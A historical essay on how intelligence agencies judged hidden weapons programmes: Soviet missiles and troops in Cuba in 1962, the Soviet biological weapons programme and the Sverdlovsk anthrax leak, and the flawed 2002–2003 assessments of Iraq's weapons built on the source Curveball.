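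Meanwhile people on the ground had begun to notice the missiles. A CIA agent's report of 18 September, reproduced in *Prelude to Crisis*, described an area of Pinar del Río province bounded by four towns, including San Cristóbal. It said guards were keeping people away from a farm at La Güira belonging to a Dr Cortina, where very secret work believed to concern missiles was going on. The report reached Washington around the time of the estimate, but by itself it could easily have referred to another SA-2 site.

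Two sightings of convoys made that explanation less likely. On 12 September a man in Havana saw about 20 long trailers heading west, driven by Soviets in civilian shirts. He estimated that the trailers were 65 to 70 feet long and said they were the longest he had ever seen in Cuba. His interrogators had him draw the missile's outline and tail fin before they showed him photographs, so the photographs could not have influenced his drawing. He then picked out the SS-4, a medium-range ballistic missile.

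The other observer was driving on 17 September when he met a convoy moving towards San Cristóbal. He counted eight trailers, seven of them apparently carrying large tubes under canvas. He thought the trailers were only about 32 feet long, less than half the length given in the earlier report. Analysts still tentatively concluded that both men had seen the same convoy. The sightings were five days apart, so the men may have seen two similar convoys.

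Lehman says both convoy reports came through Opa Locka, which suggests that the observers were refugees, while Keeley counts them among the CIA's agents. Either way, nothing in the reports indicates that the observers had been in contact with each other or with the agent who described the guarded area. Together, the reports gave a type of missile, a direction of travel and a destination.

The reports took time to arrive. The CIA circulated the first sighting on 21 September and received the second on the 27th. Between 1 and 3 October analysts prepared a target card to request photographs of a suspected SS-4 site. The target area's boundaries ran through the same four towns the agent had named.

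The request then stalled for about a week. The heads of the intelligence agencies, worried about leaks, had forbidden any mention of offensive missiles in ordinary intelligence publications. Few if any CIA analysts working on Cuba had clearance for the U-2 programme, so they did not know that September's flights were avoiding the west of the island and that nobody had arranged to take the photographs they were waiting for.

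On 9 October the officials who controlled the flights finally considered the San Cristóbal request and recommended a mission. The pilot who flew it on 14 October strayed from his planned course, but his actual and planned tracks happened to cross over San Cristóbal. By the next evening photo interpreters had found the missile site.

Accounts differ on the flight's main purpose. According to a CIA memorandum of February 1963, the route was designed to test whether the SA-2s were working and also to cover the suspected missile area. Lehman insists that San Cristóbal was the priority. In both accounts, the human reports determined where the aircraft went. The State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, which three intelligence bodies prepared on 19 October, concluded that the missiles in the photographs were probably those that observers had reported on the move in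 September.

### Penkovsky's manuals

The photographs showed long objects under canvas, trailers and launching equipment. To identify the missile and work out how soon it could fire, analysts turned to documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. He had secretly photographed Soviet military papers for the CIA and the British, including technical information on the SS-4. The CIA circulated the material under the code word IRONBARK. CIA's *Penkovskiy's Legacy* (1972) describes analysts still using his documents as a check on Soviet doctrine, organisation and equipment almost a decade later.

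A missile manual gives the missile's dimensions and lists the vehicles that accompany it, so an interpreter can compare them with what is on the ground. It also sets out the steps for preparing a launch, so the interpreter can judge how far a crew has got and what is still missing. By 19 October analysts had identified two SS-4 sites near San Cristóbal, each with eight missiles and four launchers. They put the missile's range at 1,020 nautical miles.

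Readiness was harder to judge. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA missile analyst who briefed President Kennedy, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that it would have been easy to give the president an exact time for setting up a missile, such as six and a half hours. But conditions in Cuba differed from those in the Soviet Union, so Graybeal thought it important to tell him that the time was uncertain. A manual describes what a trained crew should do with all its equipment, while the crews in Cuba were working at half-built sites in the tropics.

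The historian Benjamin Fischer rejects the common claim that Penkovsky gave Kennedy time to negotiate by showing that the missiles were not yet ready. In SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article on a popular website, he says that some missiles were ready for combat two days before the Americans found the first unfinished site. If he is right, Penkovsky's manuals still helped to identify the missiles, but analysts who judged readiness by construction work could have been badly misled.

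### Counting the Soviet troops

The estimates of Soviet personnel rose for months without reaching the true figure. The later ones come from Raymond Garthoff, a former American official, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis*:

| Date of estimate | Soviet personnel in Cuba |
|---|---|
| 18 September 1962 | about 4,200 |
| 3 October 1962 | 4,500 |
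| 22 October 1962 | 8,000–10,000 |
| 19 November 1962 | 12,000–16,000 |
| Early 1963, looking back | 22,000 |
| Later Soviet figure for October 1962 | 42,000 |

The last figure comes from Sergo Mikoyan, a Soviet scholar whose father was deputy premier during the crisis. Castro had separately put the number at 40,000. Even with months to reconsider, American analysts had found only about half the force.

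At first the CIA based its estimates of Soviet personnel largely on passenger ship arrivals. On 9 August it told Kennedy that five passenger ships had arrived, with room for about 3,000 people, and that it did not believe the passengers included combat troops. The September figure of 4,200 "technicians" included people expected on two more ships. But Soviet troops also crossed the Atlantic below deck on cargo ships. By 27 September the CIA had counted more than 100 voyages by Soviet cargo ships, about 85 of them probably carrying military equipment. If each of those 85 had also carried 300 soldiers, a count of passenger berths would have missed 25,500 men.

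The agency could have found the problem from its own figures. On 31 August it estimated that seven SA-2 sites would need 1,500 to 2,000 men. At that rate, the 12 sites confirmed by mid-September needed about 2,600 to 3,400. That would have left at most about 1,600 of the 4,200 technicians for the rest of the build-up, including the fighters, radars, missile boats and construction work.

Later estimates relied more on equipment. In February 1963, the State Department's *Report prepared for the Executive Committee* put the remaining force at 17,000, after 5,000 to 6,000 men had left with the missiles. This included 3,500 men for the SA-2s, 3,100 for anti-aircraft guns and radars, and 900 for MiG fighters. Estimating men from equipment reversed the early method of estimating German tanks from known army units, but it had a similar weakness. Analysts could not count a unit that nobody had identified,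 and their figure for each known unit depended on what sort of unit they thought it was.

Analysts at first took the forces at four military camps for tank battalions with some supporting rockets, about 1,200 men in all. After studying new photographs in November, they decided that these were mixed combat groups of reduced regimental size, with about 4,000 men, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record*. A tank looks the same from the air whether Soviet instructors plan to hand it over to the Cubans or a Soviet regiment plans to fight in it. As long as analysts expected the tanks to go to the Cubans, they had no reason to include a regiment's infantry, cooks and mechanics in their estimate.

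Soviet secrecy encouraged that mistake. Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that only five officers belonged to the first planning group, so very few people in Moscow could have revealed the size of the force. In Cuba, civilian clothes helped soldiers pass for technicians.

### The missing warheads

American analysts had photographs of the missiles but could not identify nuclear warheads in any photograph. The best human report was poor evidence of warheads. On 21 September the CIA circulated a senior Cuban official's claim that Cuba had "everything including atomic weapons". He had apparently said this in early September, when the first missiles were just arriving, so it may well have been a boast.

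An SS-4 missile was 65 feet long and needed a convoy and a cleared site. Its warhead was easier to hide because it could travel in an ordinary van and be stored in any guarded building, so US officials had to allow for the possibility that the missiles could be armed.

Washington was much less aware of the danger from tactical warheads, meant for use on or near a battlefield. Analysts had identified the FROG, a short-range artillery rocket that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, but in November they credited the Soviet ground units with only a "possible nuclear capability". According to Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, which draws on Garthoff and on Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, Cuba held 162 nuclear warheads, about 90 of them tactical. An American invasion force would have faced those weapons on the beaches, along with roughly four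 times as many Soviet troops as Washington estimated when Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles on 22 October.

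## The Soviet biological weapons programme: known buildings, unknown purpose

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the treaty came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons but allows work on vaccines and other defences, and has no system of inspection. Soviet leaders secretly went on to build the largest known biological weapons programme. American intelligence suspected some of its buildings for years, and from 1979 had evidence of a leak from one of them. But Western governments did not learn the purpose of many of the other institutes until two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

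### Vaccine plants and weapons plants

Unlike the Soviet atomic plants, a biological weapons plant needs neither rare materials nor unusual amounts of electricity. Its main equipment is fermenters, the steel tanks in which drug companies also grow microbes for vaccines and antibiotics. Some pesticides consist of bacteria too, and the commonest of these is a close relative of anthrax. (It is similarly hard to tell AI training from other computing that uses the same machines.)

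One organisation could also work on both vaccines and weapons. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how a Soviet institute developed a harmless strain of anthrax in the 1930s and used it to vaccinate farm animals and, later, people. The institute moved to Kirov during the war and became one of the army's main centres for biological weapons. Its vaccines were real, so a visitor who watched it make them would have learned nothing about the weapons.

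The quantity of agent a state holds is also a poor guide, because bacteria multiply. A state can keep a few ampoules of seed culture and some idle fermenters, and start production only when war is near. The plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Christopher Davis, who worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, points out in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that an aggressor can choose when to switch everything on. A satellite might photograph such a plant for years in peacetime without recording any sign of production.

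### Reports from Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American documents on the outbreak. In October 1979 the CIA reported an emigrant's account of an accident at a biological warfare institute, with 40 to 60 deaths. Early in 1980, a Russian-language publication in Frankfurt described an explosion and about a thousand deaths. Analysts went back to the satellite pictures and intercepts from the previous spring only after these reports. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited.

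American agencies had long suspected that Compound 19 worked on biological weapons. In March 1980 their joint *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, issued by the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, argued that so many victims implied more anthrax than any peaceful purpose required. It found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to weapons stocks, but found too little evidence of current production.

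### Why some scientists accepted the meat story

Soviet officials replied that anthrax had broken out among livestock and that people had caught it from meat sold illegally. On a tour of the United States in 1988, physicians who had dealt with the outbreak reported 96 cases (79 intestinal and 17 of the skin) and 64 deaths.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist whom the CIA had asked to review its evidence in 1980, helped arrange the tour. Meselson (1988) called the Soviet account plausible in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Anthrax was common in the region, with 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. Intestinal anthrax, probably from sausage, had killed 27 people in Yaroslavl in 1927. The physicians said they had found contaminated meat in patients' refrigerators, and they showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines.

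The timing of the cases also seemed to support the contaminated-meat explanation. Doctors believed that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within two to six days, but new cases in Sverdlovsk had appeared for about six weeks. American analysts also had difficulty explaining the later cases by inhalation, and suggested that a cloud of spores had caused the early deaths and that contaminated meat had caused the later ones.

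Meselson also doubted the American sources, most of whom were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual, although a visitor could easily miss some 70 deaths among 1.2 million people. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators, including Meselson, had found that claim unsubstantiated. This was a fair reason to trust the agencies less, but it was not evidence of where the anthrax in Sverdlovsk came from.

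### Sixty-six patients and one day's wind

In February 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President Bush that an accident at a military installation had caused the outbreak. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility. His position made the admission important, but he was repeating what the KGB had told him, and the head of his disarmament committee publicly doubted it a few months later.

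Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) gathered better evidence for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* by visiting the city in 1992 and 1993. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the team obtained a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate the families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and survivors or their families. In all, they identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

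The interviewers asked where each person had been during the day, because a map of home addresses could hide a common exposure at work. They learned where 66 patients, including some survivors, lived and worked. During the day, 57 of them had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three lived in the strip.

Nine patients had lived and regularly worked outside that part of the city. But relatives and friends said five of them had been attending reservist classes at Compound 32, an army base just south of Compound 19. A diary showed that the classes had begun on Monday 2 April.

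The researchers then obtained wind readings from the city's airport. Between the first class and the first recorded illness, on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed a wind from that direction. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres from the compound.

People fell ill along the line of one day's wind, a pattern that meat from private sellers was unlikely to produce. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already reported that the autopsies also pointed to airborne infection. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, people most often fell ill nine or ten days later, and the longest delay in a fatal case was 43 days. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, so neither side had needed meat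 to explain the late cases.

Much of the Soviet story was nevertheless true. Sheep and cattle had died, and police had seized uninspected meat at checkpoints, so roadblocks alone were weak evidence of a military accident. Bad meat was a weaker explanation for the decontamination trucks at Compound 19 and for local fire brigades washing buildings and trees.

American intelligence was right about the source of the outbreak, but some of its evidence was wrong. A CIA memorandum of about 1980 listed as suspicious the Soviet authorities' use of almost only military forces to deal with the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues found that the military had taken little or no part in the medical response. The emigrant's figure of 40 to 60 deaths was much closer to the actual toll than the thousand reported in the press. The exact toll is still uncertain, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin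 outbreaks* mentions witnesses who put it at about 105.

The Russian military continued to deny that the anthrax had come from the base. In 1998, General Valentin Yevstigneyev argued that if it had, people there would have fallen ill, and nobody did. But the government's list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19.

### How much anthrax escaped?

The size of the leak seemed important because small amounts of anthrax are legal for vaccine research. Meselson and colleagues estimated it from deaths in a ceramics factory workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2% of the workers had died. The American military had estimated that inhaling about 8,000 spores would kill half the people exposed. If susceptibility varies as widely as experiments on monkeys suggest, nine spores would then be enough to kill 2%. In the researchers' model of the cloud, each worker would have inhaled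 nine spores if 4 billion, or a few milligrams, had escaped. The estimate was 150 times larger, or nearly a gram, if they assumed a higher lethal dose and equal susceptibility.

The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 1986 that up to 10 kilograms escaped, at least ten thousand times as much as Meselson estimated. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures.

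Neither estimate shows what Compound 19 was for, because a faulty vent could release a gram from a building that held tons. People involved in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter at an anthrax production plant. If so, the size of the leak depended largely on how long the machines ran without the filter. The agencies were right about the site, but if Meselson's figures are correct, the number of victims did not support their 1980 conclusion that the quantity of anthrax was illegal. Meselson and colleagues left open what the compound had been doing.

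### Pasechnik and the visits of 1991

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons for the Soviet military. According to Davis, British intelligence already knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail about the weapons. Davis was most alarmed that some of them were strategic. These used plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person, and were intended for use against large civilian populations.

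Biopreparat hid this purpose from many of its own employees. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013), which summarise a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describe the cover stories. The public story was that the institutes did civilian work, and about 15% of their work was civilian. Employees with more access heard that the real task was defence against germ weapons. Only those with a special clearance were told about the offensive work, and at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 staff had it. If a Western service had recruited someone at Vector at random, that person would probably have sincerely denied that there was any offensive work. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, thought that only the very naive could have failed to guess, but a guess is weaker evidence than Pasechnik's direct knowledge.

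Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Davis recalls that the hosts made long speeches, limited the team's time and allowed no video. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, he entered a steel test chamber where the light supposedly did not work. When he took a colleague's torch, one of the hosts seized his hand and would not let go. Davis believed the heavy dents on the inside of the door came from explosive tests of ways to spread germs, but the hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. At Vector, the hosts talked about cloning smallpox DNA and then denied having any smallpox.

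The team found no weapons, and the sites had been cleaned before it arrived. A defensive programme may also need test chambers, for example to test masks and vaccines. Davis acknowledged that almost any research there could be explained as scientific curiosity, and that he judged it in light of what the team already knew. The visits could have discredited Pasechnik if the buildings had not matched his description. But the inspectors relied heavily on him to interpret what they saw, so the visits were only a partly independent check on his claims about the buildings' purpose.

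Soviet internal papers are better evidence, because the officials who wrote them did not expect foreigners to read them. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes a selection. The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme. According to the University of Maryland slides, he reported that by 1985 the military had "12 recipes and means for using them". Hoffman warns that Zaikov's account was very selective, and that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the West. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet his American counterpart with talking points denying that the country had biological weapons.

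### Alibek, and what remains disputed

Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, ran one of Biopreparat's largest production plants and later became its deputy director. He left for the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme.

Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's central claim, but the two men were not fully independent sources. The Americans had given Moscow summaries of what Pasechnik had said, and Alibek had personally brought the foreign ministry the Soviet reply to the 1990 protest, so he probably knew what the West already believed. His information about production was more useful as a check, since Pasechnik had run a research institute and an American team inspected Stepnogorsk in 1995. The Russian government also admitted in September 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention.

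According to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, Alibek based his account of Sverdlovsk on what colleagues had told him and dated the leak to 30 March. That was a Friday, and the reservists who fell ill did not start their classes until the following Monday, so the date is almost certainly wrong, even if he was right about the cause.

Alibek's best-known disputed claim, reported by the Jamestown Foundation in 1998, is that the programme had called for hundreds of tons of anthrax, and smaller amounts of smallpox and plague, for intercontinental missile warheads. Davis also describes such warheads as a Soviet achievement. However, the University of Maryland slides state that Alibek did not mention the warheads in his debriefings, that American intelligence does not believe they existed, and that work on one for the SS-18 missile stalled in the 1970s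 or later and was not completed. The slides accept only cluster bombs and spray tanks for medium-range aircraft, which would have suited targets in Europe better than targets in the United States.

Alibek has also described combining smallpox with other viruses. The slides list a project to put foreign genes into viruses, but according to them the Soviet Union stockpiled only unmodified germs. Davis thought such hybrids were probably at the limit of what the programme could do. An insider who is right about an organisation's purpose can still be wrong about particular weapons. An insider's story can also be entirely false, as with Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories.

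No available document shows whom the Soviet military planned to attack, or in what circumstances. Russia promised in 1992 to open its military biological sites, but the talks broke down over conditions and reciprocal visits to American laboratories. Western inspectors never got into the three main military institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. Their locations are known, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, wrote that "we do not actually know" what has happened inside them since 1992.

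## Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2007: a false finding and a correct one

In October 2002, five months before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies incorrectly told policymakers that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In 2007 the same agencies correctly concluded that a plain building in the Syrian desert contained a nuclear reactor.

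The fullest public account of the error about Iraq is *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential Silberman-Robb Commission. The commissioners could read every document the agencies had used, but the public version omits classified passages, including most of the discussion of one of the sources on biological weapons.

### What Iraq had hidden before 1991

In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no organised weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspections and defectors revealed a large programme that was pursuing several ways of enriching uranium at once and had brought Iraq much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

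The biological estimate was also far too low. Before the war, analysts thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Early in 1995, inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was disarming Iraq, confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. That August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of military industry, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had made 30,165 litres, about thirty times the estimate, and armed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agent.

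Kamel had also helped end the programme. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, Saddam ordered him in 1991 to destroy the biological weapons without telling the inspectors. Iraq therefore destroyed its stocks while still denying that it had ever had them, and later struggled to account for them. Only a few of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of these decisions.

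The Silberman-Robb Commission thought it reasonable for analysts to suspect, given this history, that Iraq still had weapons. It blamed them for letting that suspicion harden until they required proof that Iraq had none. After earlier missing weapons that Iraq had concealed well, they now mistook an actual lack of weapons for concealment.

### Curveball

From January 2000, Washington received reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany, whom the Americans called Curveball. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he said Iraq had built seven mobile plants for making biological agents, kept them at six sites and started production in three of them. The story was plausible because a government expecting inspectors might well put its fermenters on trucks.

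German intelligence, which the commission's public report does not name, questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. It passed its results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the human-source branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency. By September 2001, Defense HUMINT had circulated almost 100 reports. It considered itself a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. They could check whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but had no way to find out whether he had worked where he claimed.

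Before the war, one American official met Curveball, in May 2000, to look for medical evidence that he had survived an accident at one of the plants. The examination was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. His English mattered more than the hangover. The Germans, who were the Americans' only channel to him, had given his lack of English as one reason he could not speak to Americans, so they had been wrong about something easy to check.

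By early 2001 the Germans were describing Curveball as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his story, and that the German service would deny this if asked officially.

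Meanwhile the official wording became more confident:

| Date | American judgement on Iraq's biological weapons |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Iraq is "probably continuing work" to develop and produce agents |
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but the agencies cannot confirm it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
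| October 2002 | "High confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons |

Curveball supplied most of the information behind this change, but his reports had stopped by the autumn of 2001. The commission dates only one new report on mobile laboratories to 2002, and it came from a man the CIA soon judged to be a fabricator.

### The reports that seemed to confirm his story

The October 2002 estimate attributed its judgement on mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". These were Curveball and three people who had each supplied a single report. One, an asylum seeker, recanted in October 2003. Another had come to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam. Defense HUMINT warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The third described fermenters on trucks and railway cars, and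 the rest of the commission's account of him is classified.

A CIA memorandum that December listed further support for Curveball's account: other intelligence had confirmed that some of the buildings he described existed, UNSCOM had found Iraqi military papers that discussed "mobile fermentation", and American contractors had supposedly copied his design and shown that it worked. The Iraqi papers were independent evidence that Iraqis had thought of the idea, but not that they had carried it out. As the head of the CIA group dealing with Germany argued at the time, the buildings showed only that Curveball had been there, not that he knew of any biological work there. The contractors apparently never copied the design. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg found that nobody had produced anything beyond drawings. Even a working copy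 would only have shown that a chemical engineer could design a plausible plant.

Satellite pictures from 2001 directly contradicted him. They showed a six-foot-high wall across the route that the trailers supposedly took at Djerf al-Naddaf, one of his main sites. Analysts discounted this evidence, speculating that the Iraqis had built a temporary wall to deceive satellites.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the analysts were 80% sure Curveball was truthful. They thought pictures would show a wall on the route he described 5% of the time if he was truthful and 30% of the time if he was lying. Seeing the wall should then lower their confidence to 40%. But if they assume Iraq would put up false walls at a real weapons site, they may decide a wall is equally likely either way and remain 80% sure. Deception was possible, but the analysts had no evidence of it at this site. They treated the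 failure to find the trailers in much the same way. The CIA wrote in a memorandum to a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

Officers in the CIA's operations directorate argued against using Curveball in the weeks before Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, spoke to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany warned that the German service could not verify his reports. The division chief later told the commission that he had raised the problem with the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin. Tenet denied this, and McLaughlin said he did not remember it. The commission did not settle who was right, but found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about these doubts.

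After the invasion, American analysts interviewed Curveball's former supervisors and relatives. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said his secret work began, and travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998 when, by his account, an accident killed 12 colleagues. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports in May. It suspected that he had lied to get asylum, and found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had directed him. Curveball had recognised parts of his mobile plants in two captured trailers, but the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

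### The conversations Powell played

Powell opened his case with recordings of intercepted conversations, according to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003). The Americans intercepted the first on 26 November 2002, the day before inspections resumed. In it, a colonel in the Republican Guard, an elite part of the Iraqi army, tells a brigadier general that he has a "modified vehicle" from the al-Kindi company and asks what to say if an inspector sees it. The general is worried that the colonel's unit has something left. The colonel replies, "We evacuated everything. We don't have anything left."

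Powell stressed that the colonel had said "evacuated", not "destroyed", and concluded that the Iraqis were hiding banned equipment. Neither officer says what the vehicle was for, though Powell's reading is a natural one. Powell said that Al-Kindi had worked on prohibited weapons systems, and Iraq did have missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, one of the few things American intelligence got right. The colonel may therefore have had something illegal to hide that was unrelated to biological or chemical weapons.

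In the other conversation, from 30 January 2003, a headquarters officer tells an officer in the field that inspectors are looking for "forbidden ammo". He reminds the field officer of an order to clean out scrap and abandoned areas and make sure nothing is there, and tells him to destroy the message after carrying out its instructions. Powell took this as an order to remove evidence before the inspectors came.

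But Powell had just told the Council that inspectors had found 12 empty chemical warheads on 16 January, and that Iraq had promised four days later to search for more. An army keeping that promise would also tell its units to search their scrap heaps. The instruction to destroy the message fits Powell's reading better, since an openly cooperating government would have had good reason to keep it. But officers who feared blame for a forgotten shell might have wanted no written record.

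PBS (2003) describes another recording, in which a senior officer appears to order the removal of the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. This is the only one of the three conversations that mentions a chemical weapon. But an army without nerve agents might still mention them in instructions for protecting its own troops, and might stop mentioning them if it knew the Americans were listening. No later testimony from the speakers has settled what any of them meant.

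Iraq's foreign minister said that any amateur could have fabricated the recordings, in a reply that Iraq's ambassador sent to the UN (Aldouri, 2003, *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*). This did not help Iraq's case, because it did not explain the vehicle or the order.

The recordings were good evidence that Iraqi officers were hiding something from inspectors, but weak evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. Assessing the whole speech, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) likewise accepted that Iraq was obstructing the inspectors but found no hard evidence that it still had banned weapons. Even a disarmed Iraq had a motive to appear to have them. Before the war, one human source had told American intelligence that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because that would be suicidal in the Middle East. Several others had said that Iraq had none, but intelligence officers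 tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

### Trucks, bunkers and aluminium tubes

The physical evidence had the same weakness as the intercepts. Powell showed satellite pictures of four munitions bunkers at Taji, near Baghdad. One picture showed a guard post and a decontamination truck beside a bunker, and both were gone by the time inspectors arrived. According to the Iraqi letter, Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, who knew the site, told the Council that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

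Pictures of trucks at ammunition depots also led analysts to raise their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile from between 10 and 100 tons to between 100 and 500 tons. After the war, the agency that interpreted the pictures concluded that the trucks had probably been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. Analysts had also misread an apparent increase in activity because they did not know how much satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had grown. It more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. If trucks appear in one picture out of five, 10 pictures will show them twice and 20 pictures will show them four times, even if the depot is no busier.

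The nuclear judgement depended mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most American agencies thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, since they could be used in them. But their dimensions and material matched those of tubes for conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets best explained the purchases.

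Signals intelligence could not settle these questions either. The National Security Agency could not read the Iraqi communications most likely to concern weapons programmes, and most of the purchases it detected were of goods that also had civilian uses.

### Analysts' error or political pressure?

The British inquiry, chaired by Lord Butler, reported in July 2004. Its conclusions, reproduced in Fox News' *Raw Data*, state that Britain had few primary human sources in Iraq and that post-war checks threw doubt on a high proportion of them. An article published by the CIA quotes Butler's finding that assessments had placed "greater weight" on some of these sources' reports than they could reasonably bear, and adds that he found a weakness in how the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, checked its own reports.

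BASIC (2004), a British and American security research group, quotes the Butler review as saying that reliance on dissident Iraqis was not a major cause of Britain's weak human intelligence. A summary from the Acronym Institute misstates this conclusion, saying that Butler found too much reliance on dissidents. British agents inside Iraq had been unreliable too. The Acronym Institute also reports Butler's verdict that the government had pushed the evidence to its "outer limits" but that politicians had not deliberately distorted it.

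The Silberman-Robb Commission also found no evidence that political pressure had changed a judgement. Every analyst it questioned denied changing a conclusion for political reasons, and an internal CIA inquiry reached the same conclusion. The timing supports this finding, since Curveball's reports led the agencies to raise their estimate of the biological weapons threat in 2000, before George W. Bush took office.

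Political pressure may still have influenced the analysts. People who adjust their views to suit their superiors may not notice or admit it. The senior intelligence officer for the region described a "climate" before the war in which analysts increasingly thought an invasion inevitable. An Energy Department analyst said that nobody had pressed his department to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but that it "did not want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Policymakers gave the agencies only three weeks to write the October 2002 estimate.

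After the war, two analysts at the CIA's weapons centre pressed for corrections to its biological and chemical assessments, and both said managers then made them leave the centre. This shows that managers there discouraged dissent, but not that the White House was responsible. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of the centre's analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical directorate.

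The inquiries also had limited scope. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the Silberman-Robb commissioners as saying they had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. According to BASIC, the Senate Intelligence Committee postponed its examination of the White House's role until after the 2004 election. There is therefore fairly good evidence that analysts were not ordered to reach the wrong conclusion, but it does not show how much the approaching war discouraged them from reconsidering.

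The commission criticised the agencies as much for hiding their doubts as for being wrong. The October 2002 estimate called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, and did not disclose that the agencies had no direct access to him. The president's daily intelligence briefing repeated similar claims day after day, which could look like growing confirmation even when every report came from the same person.

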